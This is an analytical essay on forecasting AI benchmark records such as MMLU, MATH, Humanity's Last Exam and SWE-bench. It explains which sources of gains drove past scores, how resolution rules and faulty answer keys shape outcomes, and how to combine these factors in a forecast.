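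The two surprises had different causes. The MMLU record rose because DeepMind pretrained Gopher and then Chinchilla. Nearly the whole rise on MATH came from a single system, Minerva, which Google happened to announce on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If Google had announced it a day later, the record at resolution would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

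The paper that introduced MATH found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that for substantial progress "we will need algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". This was largely right, but anyone who took it as a reason to expect slow progress was wrong, because the improvements arrived in less than a year and a half.

### How Minerva reached 50% on MATH

Minerva started from PaLM and added three things.

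The first was more training on technical text. Google collected 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and from web pages containing formulas, about 5% of the size of PaLM's original training data, and trained Minerva on 26 billion of them. Earlier collections of web text had often left out the formulas.

Minerva also wrote out a chain of thought before each answer, and Google took a majority vote over many attempts at each problem. Voting added almost 17 points, so Minerva would have solved only about a third of the problems with one attempt at each. Voting therefore accounted for roughly two-fifths of the rise from 7%, and it required no extra training.

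Size mattered less. The 540-billion-parameter version scored only 7 points higher than the 62-billion-parameter version, despite having 8.7 times as many parameters. Such a slow rise in scores with size also helps explain why Davidson and colleagues' survey estimated such implausibly large compute-equivalent gains for Minerva on MATH.

The three ingredients were publicly known in 2021, at least in outline, but forecasters would still have had to guess that someone would combine them in a very large model and report a MATH score within the year.

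### What the resolution rules let in

Steinhardt's rule for MATH allowed any model that had not trained on the test set. Models could be fine-tuned, including on the benchmark's own practice problems, and could use "scratch space" to work out answers. The MMLU rule was stricter about training. According to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, eligible models "must not have been specifically trained on data from the MMLU dataset".

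The published MATH rule did not mention calculators. One of the dataset's creators had ruled them out early in 2022, but in a comment under a different question, Barnett's (2021) *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* on the forecasting site Metaculus. The creator argued that many contest problems become much easier with a program that can try a thousand possible answers, and that the people who took MATH for comparison had no calculators either. Some readers objected that a language model is itself a program running on a computer, so the line was arbitrary. The reply was that school exams ban calculators without banning mental arithmetic.

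| Source of gain | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own practice data | Allowed | Barred |
| Fine-tuning on other material | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chain of thought, majority voting | Allowed | Not ruled out |
| Calculator or code | Barred | Not ruled out |
| Looking up documents | Not mentioned | Not ruled out |

The ban on calculators made a difference to scores. In August 2023, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code, almost 15 points above the record that counted for the forecasts in June.

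The MMLU rule excluded models trained on MMLU's own questions, but developers could still train on any number of multiple-choice questions from elsewhere. The leaderboard that the rule uses to settle doubtful cases even lists the fine-tuned version of GPT-3. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, training on such questions raised older base models' scores by more than 8 points. A forecaster who thought the rule excluded this training would have left out one of the easiest gains available.

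Under both rules, a developer had to publish the score in a paper or through an official channel, but didn't have to release the model. One participant in the Hypermind contest later said they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Everyone else was partly forecasting when OpenAI would announce an advance it had already made.

### Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023

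In July 2022, after the first round of forecasts had gone badly, Steinhardt published his own for the following June. He and his research group spent an hour on them. Unusually, he listed possible sources of improvement and gave a number for most of them.

For MATH, Steinhardt thought the biggest opportunity was a better way of choosing among Minerva's attempts at each problem. The 62-billion-parameter version scored about 43% by majority vote, but for at least 68% of the problems, its 256 attempts included a correct solution with sound reasoning. A method that always picked the correct solution would therefore add 25 points, and Steinhardt found it easy to imagine a gain of 8.

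He expected about 5 points from more training on mathematical text, because Minerva hadn't been trained on even one full pass through the text it had. There wasn't much more text to find, since he estimated that all of arXiv, the main archive of papers in mathematics and physics, came to only about 20 billion tokens. Better chain-of-thought prompting might add another 3 to 5 points, or 10 at most.

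A better base model came lower on the list. PaLM had too little training text for its size, and Steinhardt estimated from published charts that correcting this would help about as much as making the model four times bigger. Since a factor of 8.7 had been worth 7 points, a factor of 4 should be worth

7 × log 4 / log 8.7 ≈ 4.5

points, and he settled on about 4. He gave a larger model "a couple percent". Neither seemed certain to happen within a year, given the cost.

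He also gave a 50% chance that someone would try using a calculator if a large laboratory worked on mathematics at all. He was going to judge the question, but he was counting a method that his co-creator said was not allowed.

Adding up the list, Steinhardt thought a gain of 21 points was the most likely result if a large organisation made a serious effort. He then checked this against two cruder methods:

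- **The trend.** MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month. Another year at that rate would give 85%. Other benchmarks had usually slowed after their first big jump, so he assumed 60% of the old speed, which gave 71%.
- **The chance of nothing happening.** He counted six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If they arrive at random, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For large mathematics projects, at about 1.1 a year, it is 33%. The two are probably correlated, and a new model might never take the test, so he put the chance of no significant progress at 12%.

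The final forecast had a median of 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. The forecaster had raised the median slightly towards the Metaculus median of 74%.

For MMLU he relied more on the trend, because more teams had tried the benchmark and progress had been steadier. He estimated the historical rate at 1.2 points a month and assumed it would fall by a quarter, which gave a forecast gain of 10.8 points over the year.

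He also noticed that existing models had complementary strengths. Chinchilla held the record, but Minerva was far better on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects. With its majority vote, it scored 75.0% on those subjects against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A system as good as the better of the two on every subject would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. Steinhardt gave this a 65% chance of happening, since Google and DeepMind were then separate laboratories and one of them would have to train a new model. He expected about 3 more points from further work on mathematics, and gave a 20% chance that systems able to look things up would contribute.

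His list also included fine-tuning, which he called a potentially easy source of improvement. It seemed to add 10 points, judging by the two GPT-3 entries on the leaderboard. He started from 74.2% and added only 5 points for all remaining easy improvements, which gave 79.2%. He noted that the trend pointed to 85% and settled on a median of 82%. The Hypermind median was then 72.5%, below what combining two existing models would have given.

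### What produced the 2023 scores

On 30 June 2023, the MMLU record was GPT-4's 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. The MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile. These forecasts were good after the previous year's misses, but two questions are very few to judge a forecaster on.

Steinhardt's reasoning about MMLU also held up. He had said that improvements would come from better language models in general, mainly through scale, rather than from work aimed at the benchmark. GPT-4 set the record with five examples in the prompt and without chain of thought, fine-tuning or documents to consult. He concluded that the gain came mainly from scaling, and that he had slightly underestimated how much scaling would help. Because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of GPT-4, "scaling" may include better training text and better methods.

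Flan-PaLM gained only 5.9 points from fine-tuning, compared with the earlier gain of 10. Its score of 75.2% still passed Hypermind's median forecast for the following June. GPT-4 then scored 11 points higher than Flan-PaLM without fine-tuning.

MATH was more complicated. The record came from Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who fine-tuned GPT-4 on mathematics. The score rose from 50.3% to 69.6%, a gain of 19.3 points, though Steinhardt put it at 18. He guessed how much each source contributed, and the table compares his guess with what he had expected a year earlier, in percentage points.

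| Source | Expected in 2022 | Steinhardt's guess in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among attempts | 8, at most 25 | About 10, but ineligible |
| More mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better chains of thought | 3–5, at most 10 | 8, from training on worked solutions |
| Better balance of model size and text | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More pretraining text | Not considered | 2 |

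By this account, the better base model contributed 11 of the 18 points (4 + 5 + 2). He had expected about 6, and had doubted that it would happen at all.

The 8 points for worked solutions are the least certain figure. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions, kept those that reached the right answer and fine-tuned the model on them. They did this only to make the solutions easier to divide into steps, not to teach new skills, and they didn't report it as an improvement. Steinhardt credited it with 8 points because a similar procedure had raised another model's score from 74% to 82% on GSM8K, the easier set of school problems. The figure is also roughly what remained after he had estimated the other contributions. Still, a large effect is plausible, because very little training on the form of an answer greatly raised small models' scores on MATH problems in later experiments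 by Wang and Heckel.

The term is minus 1 because Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. But they filtered their text more carefully, and GPT-4's pretraining data may have included plenty of mathematics, so even the sign of this term is uncertain.

The source of improvement that Steinhardt had ranked first produced a gain about as large as he had predicted. Lightman and colleagues trained a second model to check each step of a solution and used it to pick the best attempt. This method scored about 10 points higher than majority voting, but the score was ineligible because they had trained the checker on data that the rule didn't allow. If it had counted, the MATH record would have been close to 80%, well above Steinhardt's median.

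The MATH forecast was close partly because its errors cancelled out. The base model helped more than expected, the extra mathematical text was not added, and the rule removed the largest improvement in the answering procedure. Steinhardt judged his reasoning "good but not great". He said he had forgotten that larger models usually get more training text and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. He also warned that companies might include tricks like the worked solutions in their standard training without reporting it, which would make forecasts like his harder to score.

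### Metaculus, Hypermind and a forecasting tournament

The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt in 2023. Its forecasts were a little higher than his, which helped on MMLU more than it hurt on MATH. Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August 2022, a month longer, and could have read his published reasoning. Their median for MATH, 64.1% in July, was reasonable, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. The participant who had known GPT-4's score suspected that the site made the MMLU error worse by plotting the current record beside the question, which would have pulled poorly informed forecasts towards that record.

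The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also collected forecasts on some of the same benchmarks. Some of its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual results.

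| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more. Some of them may not have heard of Minerva, which appeared at about the time they made their first forecasts. But the Forecasting Research Institute found the experts and superforecasters almost equally accurate over all 38 tournament questions that have resolved, which also cover subjects like climate technology and nuclear weapons.

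It also found that individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts may have beaten the first rule but did not beat the second. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, on which such rules do well. But on MATH, assuming no change would have been far off, and extending the trend would have overshot the June 2023 score by about 15 points, unless the forecaster also predicted the slowdown as well as Steinhardt did.

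The tournament's participants seem to have been especially wrong about training spending, the source of gain that turned out to matter most on MMLU. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. In 2023, Cotra herself guessed that a training run would pass $1 billion by 2025. Anyone who expected training budgets to stay as low as the participants did had little reason to expect a model like GPT-4, let alone its successors.

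Over longer periods, even the best forecasters underestimated MATH scores. In 2021, the Hypermind median for June 2025 was just over 50%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. A year later, when Minerva's result was known, the Metaculus median for the same date was 88%. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had reached about 95% in September 2024 through reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. Steinhardt's 2022 list included a similar idea, fine-tuning a model to reason in steps instead of just prompting it, but he allowed at most 10 points for everything in that category.

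Metaculus did better on MMLU, with medians of 88% for mid-2024 and 93% for mid-2025. Leading models had passed 90% by January 2025.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. None of these benchmarks tests academic knowledge the way MMLU does, but the participants gave reasons for their predictions, and Epoch AI has compared their reasons with the results. Scores in the table are percentages except on RE-Bench, where 0 is the starting code's score and 1 is a human expert's.

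| Benchmark | What it tests | End of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24 | 40 | 40.7 |

These forecasts were much better than those from 2021. Two median forecasts were almost exact, and the errors went in both directions. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of the participants' 80% intervals contained the result. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise calls the combined forecast about right on benchmarks. The participants were hardly typical, since half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. But Epoch AI found no significant difference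 in accuracy between that half and those who expected it later.

Participants overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, and their forecasts are the clearest case of people predicting a score from where they expected gains to come from. Some argued that the benchmark's coding tasks suited reasoning models well. Others pointed out that laboratories tuned their models for this benchmark, which Anthropic often put first in its announcements. Epoch AI thinks both points were broadly correct, but the score still ended 7 points below the median forecast. Faulty questions probably don't explain the shortfall, since they make up only an estimated 5–10% of the test. In Epoch AI's runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so the necessary abilities existed, but no single model had all of them.

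The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Many participants thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of unwelcome scrutiny, but companies published them anyway. On OSWorld, cautious participants overestimated how much the tasks depend on interpreting images of the screen, a weakness of language models. A model can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen.

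In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after it was about 10% too high. The news made people more accurate, though they overreacted a little. They also had to account for a change of tester, because the 25% was OpenAI's own figure, while the survey used scores from Epoch AI, which measured o3 at 18.7%.

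Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, a stricter question on the same benchmark, resolved as "no". The listed reasons for doubt included a ban on tools and errors in perhaps 10% of the benchmark's questions. Both reasons were sensible, but the best score was so far below 85% that the outcome hardly tested them.

### Forecasts for 2026

Final scores for 2026 are not in yet, but Cotra has already assessed some of her own forecasts. In January she predicted the length of software tasks that AI agents would be able to complete about half the time by December, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best model at the time could handle tasks of about five hours. The long-run trend, a doubling a little less than twice a year, implied somewhat under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. A model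 released in February already measured about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very imprecise, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long.

In August she reviewed ten more predictions, about tasks such as planning a party or making a short film. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. She had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems earned perfect scores. She had given it only a 20% chance of producing a paper good enough for a top journal. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, which she thought surpassed that milestone in spirit, although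 some people doubted that the agents could write up the work well enough. Weddings still needed human planners. Her forecasts were about tasks, not the sources of gains, so they can't show whether she was right about the causes.

For Humanity's Last Exam, the resolution rule may matter more than the forecaster's view of AI. On a question Metaculus lists as similar to Barnett's, 24 forecasters expected the best score before 2026 to be 49.5%, with a range from 44.7% to 56.7%. Zoom's tool-assisted system reached 53.0% by the end of 2025, which is within that range. But the top score on the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, one of the exam's organisers, was 38.3% in early February 2026, which is below it.

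Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) uses that dashboard, and only the scores displayed there at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 18 December will count. The highest scores reported by October were 60.9% without tools and 70.0% with them, but a forecaster who starts from either number also has to check whether the Center for AI Safety has tested those models, and how.

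## How the source of a gain should change a forecast

Once a forecaster knows which systems count towards a record, they still have to estimate how fast the record will rise. The source of the last gain helps with that estimate only if it affects what is likely to happen next. Sources differ in how soon they can produce a gain, how large the gain can be, whether anyone can repeat it and whether it also applies to other tests.

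### How the sources compare

The sizes in this table are in percentage points, for the systems and tests named.

| Source | How soon a gain can arrive | Measured size | Repeatable? | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | When a developer finishes a large training run | 7.5 on MMLU (Chinchilla), about 24 on SimpleQA (GPT-4.5) | Yes, at a steeply rising cost | To most tests |
| Practice with the question format | Within days | 24 on MMLU for T5, little for current models | Hardly | To tests in the same format |
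| Reasoning training and longer thinking | Within weeks or months | About 9 on SimpleQA (o1), far more in mathematics | Yes, while developers can keep adding compute | Strongly to reasoning, weakly to recall |
| Search and code | At once, if the rule allows them | 4–17 on Humanity's Last Exam | Switching them on works once, but models can learn to use them better | To tests that allow them |
| More attempts per question | At once | 5–8 on Humanity's Last Exam, 17 on MATH | With shrinking returns | To tests where the system can pick out its best answer |

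Over a few weeks, the fast sources of gains matter most, because a developer can apply them to a model it already has. Their gains can also be very large. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately simple harness on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults. It solved about 33% of the problems. With the best public harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2%, though two releases share that name, so the two results may come from different weights. Knowledge benchmarks leave less room for such gains, because a closed-book test has no harness to improve.

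A forecast for a year or more ahead should depend on whether the gain can be repeated. A gain that can't be repeated should raise the forecast's starting point but not its slope. For example, when fine-tuning added ten points to GPT-3's score on MMLU, a forecaster would have been wrong to expect another ten from the next round of practice questions.

### Leaderboard scores and general ability

A forecasting question about a leaderboard resolves on the score, regardless of where the gains came from. If a model gains seven points on MMLU because its developer trained it on multiple-choice questions, the record still rises by seven points. The source of a gain therefore matters to a forecast only if it affects later scores.

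Someone who wants to know how capable AI systems have become also has to ask where those seven points came from, because they may be almost no guide to what the model can do elsewhere. Leaked answers are the extreme case, since points from memorised answers won't carry over to a new test. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested for leakage by asking models to write out the answer options of MMLU questions and checking whether they reproduced the originals. It flagged about 35% of the questions for a DeepSeek model and very few for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The method counts a question as leaked if the model reproduces even one option closely enough, so 35% may be too high.

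One way to filter out such effects is to combine many benchmarks into a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with the equation

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, but enough of the tests overlapped to put all the models on one scale.

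The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model against those two. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar measure, gives the main reasons for combining benchmarks: developers stop using old ones as they saturate, and a measure based on only one would share its defects. However, the resulting number has no meaning outside the index, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out.

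The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less than one might expect. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the Epoch index with a measure based on different tests and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

A gain in general capability should raise scores on many benchmarks by roughly the amounts the equation predicts, while a gain from practice or leaks should show up as one score that is too high for the model's index. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81% of the variation on average. Among the exceptions, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, which suggests that Anthropic had concentrated on code.

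But a combined index is no substitute for a knowledge test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates capability at 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.28 for o1 at high effort. GPT-4.5 ranks below o1 on this scale, although it scored about 15 points higher on SimpleQA. The benchmarks in the index lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so reasoning training raises a model's score more than stored facts do. Forecasts of closed-book recall based on such an index will probably be too high for models whose gains came from post-training.

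### Gains that nobody has combined yet

Some improvement is already available when a forecast is made. If one team has published a better model and another a better answering procedure, someone can combine the two without inventing anything. In 2022, for example, Steinhardt estimated the effect of combining Chinchilla and Minerva.

A simple way to look for such gains is to count the questions that at least one system has answered correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that this share was 87%, about six points above the record, so a system that combined all the models' strengths could beat the record by about six points.

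This is an upper estimate because the count, like pass@k, includes lucky answers that a combined system might not recognise as right. The count is useless on a multiple-choice test.

The alternative is to add up published gains and then reduce the total for overlap. Suppose the tool-assisted record on Humanity's Last Exam is 65%, set by a model that makes one attempt per question. Heavier modes have added 5 to 8 points to other models, so simple addition gives 70–73%. Some of that gain will probably overlap with what the model already does. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on pretraining methods, the combined gain was about two-thirds of the sum of the separate gains, measured in logarithms. Using that ratio as a rough guide reduces the 5–8 points to about 3–5.

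The expected gain also depends on whether anyone will do it and publish the score in time. With a 70% chance of that, the expected gain is between 2 and 4 points. This estimate is rough, but it doesn't require guessing about future research, so it belongs in a forecast before anything more speculative.

### The chance of a new base model

A new base model either arrives before the deadline or doesn't, so it needs a probability. If such models appear at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, their arrivals form what statisticians call a Poisson process, and the chance of none in *T* years is

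P(none) = e^(−*λT*)

For example, Steinhardt counted 1.7 record-setting language models a year up to mid-2022. At that rate, the chance of no new record-setting model is 65% over three months, 43% over six months, 18% over one year and 3% over two. A forecast that allows for only one new model leaves out the 51% chance of two or more within a year.

The current rate of new base models is hard to establish, because developers often don't disclose whether a release uses new pretraining. The rate that matters for the forecast is lower, because not every new base model gets an eligible score on the benchmark. If only half do, the rate falls to 0.85 a year, and the chance that none appears within a year rises from 18% to 43%.

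Post-training takes time, so a new base model may not set a record straight away, as with GPT-4.5 on GPQA. If developers need four months to turn a new base model into a record-setting system, only base models that arrive in the first eight months of a one-year forecast can lead to a record within that year. If new base models arrive at a rate of 1.7 a year, the chance that none arrives in those eight months is 32%.

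The timing of a model release depends partly on when earlier models came out, which a Poisson process doesn't account for. If every leading laboratory released a larger model last month, the next one is probably further off than the formula implies. Competitors also tend to release models at about the same time, which leaves longer gaps between clusters of releases. The formula is therefore a starting point for a forecaster who knows nothing about the developers' plans, and news of a finished training run should override it.

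### The ceiling set by faulty answer keys

A perfect system can't score 100% on a test that marks some right answers as wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, some had two right answers or none, and others lacked necessary context, such as an equation from the original exam paper. The experts found faults in more than 9% of the sample and in 57% of its virology questions. The worst subjects contain relatively few questions, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.49%.

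If a perfect system got every faulty question wrong, it would score about 93.5%. If it picked one of the four options at random on those questions, it would get a quarter of them right and score about 95%. Since leading models had passed 90% by January 2025, only memorisation could have added more than about five points after that. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. They suspect that the models had seen the faulty answers in training.

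The ceiling for Humanity's Last Exam is much lower and less certain. The benchmark's Nature paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes two audits. In each, students from leading US universities worked through 200 questions in full, and the organisers and question authors discussed any disagreements with them. The organisers fixed common problems after the first audit. They estimate that experts still disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions, which would put the ceiling at about 85%.

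The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on an outside check by FutureHouse, which found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers in those two subjects or showed them to be misleading. The organisers put the figure at 18% in their own review of biology, chemistry and health. They say it would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to reject a question, so much of the difference comes from how many experts have to agree. They also argue that some answers rest on the question writers' unpublished laboratory experience, which outsiders can't look up.

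The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. It passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One faulty question concerns a method in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects each word by comparing its own probabilities with the draft's. The question is how often the second model accepts if the two models are identical. The answer key gave a rate below 100%, because hardware introduces small rounding differences. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, since the two sets of probabilities are the same.

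Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which has no effect on scores. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 20.0% to 50.2% on the questions with a corrected statement or answer, a gain of 30.1 points. It gained 7.85 points on all the text-only questions. Dividing the second gain by the first suggests that about 26% of the questions had a correction that could change a score.

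The ceiling should be higher than 74%, because some corrections only made the wording clearer and left the answer alone. On the corrected questions, Opus 4.6 matched the old version about 40% as often as the new one, and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 17% as often. If a perfect system fell in that range, it would score between 78% and 84% on the original test. This estimate generously assumes that all the uncertain questions have correct answers. It may still be too low, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find and repair faulty questions. If reviewers leaned towards the models' answers, they will have counted some sound questions as faulty.

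Correcting the exam's answer key raised the scores of seven models by 7.8 to 11.5 points, about as much as many models gain from using tools. The models' ranking stayed the same. The organisers plan to update the exam regularly, so unless a forecasting question specifies which version counts, it could resolve several points higher or lower for reasons unrelated to AI.

### A worked forecast

The following example shows how much each of these things can matter. The inputs are invented, although some are close to recent figures. The closed-book record on a benchmark is 61%, the benchmark's ceiling is 85%, and the task is to forecast the record a year from now.

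Gains tend to shrink near a ceiling, so it is easier to forecast the share of the remaining gap that developers will close. Let *s* be the current record, *K* the ceiling, *a* the share of the gap that post-training closes by itself, *d* the extra share that a new base model adds, and *p* the chance that one arrives in time. The expected record is then

*s* + (*K* − *s*)(*a* + *pd*)

Here the gap is 24 points. Post-training alone closes 25% of it, which gives 67.0%. With a new base model the share is 45%, which gives 71.8%. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances:

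- With an 80% chance of a new base model, the mean is 0.8 × 71.8 + 0.2 × 67.0 = 70.8.
- With a 20% chance, it is 0.2 × 71.8 + 0.8 × 67.0 = 68.0.

Two forecasters who disagree completely about whether a new base model is coming therefore end up less than three points apart. If the rule allows tools, which add 8.4 points at the start, the record begins at 69.4, the gap shrinks to 15.6 points, and the mean is 75.8 with an 80% chance of a new base model. Misreading the rule would put the forecast off by five points, which is more than would result from misjudging whether a new base model is coming.

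That order depends on the inputs. Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the rest the same. The fourth column is the difference between the second and third, calculated before rounding. The last column shows the effect of allowing tools when the chance of a new base model is 80%.

| Change | Mean at 20% chance | Mean at 80% chance | Effect of the chance | Effect of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
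| None | 68.0 | 70.8 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Tools add only 4.1 points | 68.0 | 70.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| New base model closes 60% of the gap | 68.7 | 73.7 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Record starts at 30 | 46.0 | 52.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Ceiling is 75 | 65.1 | 66.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Ceiling is 95 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

The base model matters more than the tools in the second, third and fourth rows. Claude Fable 5.1 gained 4.1 points from tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so the order may already have reversed for the strongest closed-book models. It also reverses on a young benchmark with a low record, where a better model has far more room to raise the score. On an old benchmark near its ceiling, the source of a gain hardly matters.

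The ceiling has the largest effect. Changing it from 75 to 95 moves the mean at an 80% chance by 8.2 points. Audits of Humanity's Last Exam disagree enough to make choosing a ceiling difficult, so time spent on the answer key may improve a forecast more than time spent on the developers' plans.

Small shifts in the mean can still matter for a question about a threshold. Suppose actual results scatter around 67.0 without a new base model and around 71.8 with one, and that the standard deviation is 4 points in both cases (also an invented figure). The probability that the record passes 70% is then 32% if a new base model has a 20% chance of arriving, and 58% if it has an 80% chance.

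### Extending the trend or adding up the sources

A forecaster may not need all this arithmetic, and can instead extend the trend in past record scores. That trend already includes gains from new base models, better post-training and better answering procedures, in the proportions developers have actually used. The forecaster therefore doesn't need secret information about training runs or a guess at how the gains overlap.

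Pimpale and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this approach. They took 38 models with results on six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and repeatedly fitted forecasting methods to the older models to predict the best scores among newer ones. The methods started from either a model's release date or its training compute, and predicted the benchmark score either directly or through a measure of general ability. That measure was either a rating based on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers or a combined score that best summarises results across benchmarks. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the root mean square, which penalises large misses).

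| Starting from | Directly | Through users' votes | Through a combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Forecasts based on the date and a broad measure of ability were more accurate than forecasts based on training compute, even though the test supplied each new model's true compute figure, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. The best method still had an error of about 8 points, nearly three times the difference that the chance of a new base model made in the worked example.

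Forecasting is even harder without past scores, because reasoning about what a test demands is a poor substitute for them. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to predict the published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from descriptions of the tests alone. It missed by about 15 points on average, and by 14.5 on knowledge tests. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students missed by 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 from always guessing the average score.

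However, the comparison by Pimpale and colleagues doesn't fully test forecasting by source. Training compute is only one source of gains, and they counted only pretraining compute, so their compute-based methods left out post-training. Release date reflects gains from all sources combined. The errors in the table are also noisy because there were few data points for the best scores.

A trend forecast can fail when the mix of sources behind the gains changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models' capability grows by 0.55 units a year, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and extends that trend to 2028. The researchers call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. They also show that the same method, applied in September 2024, would have somewhat underestimated later progress. Every model that raised the frontier in the following year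 was a reasoning model, and a line fitted to earlier models could not account for that change.

The turning point estimated from the data was April 2024. Growth was 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A forecast that kept the old rate for the next year would have ended up 0.34 units too low, about the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. But the turning point came months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation. The method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so the change of pace may be partly noise.

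Someone who favors trend forecasts can answer that few people predicted the size of the gains from reasoning models by thinking about where gains come from, either. Forecasts for the end of 2025 allow a comparison. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published trend forecasts for January 2026 on three of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, whose participants could reason however they liked.

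| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench | 66 | 62 | 82 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

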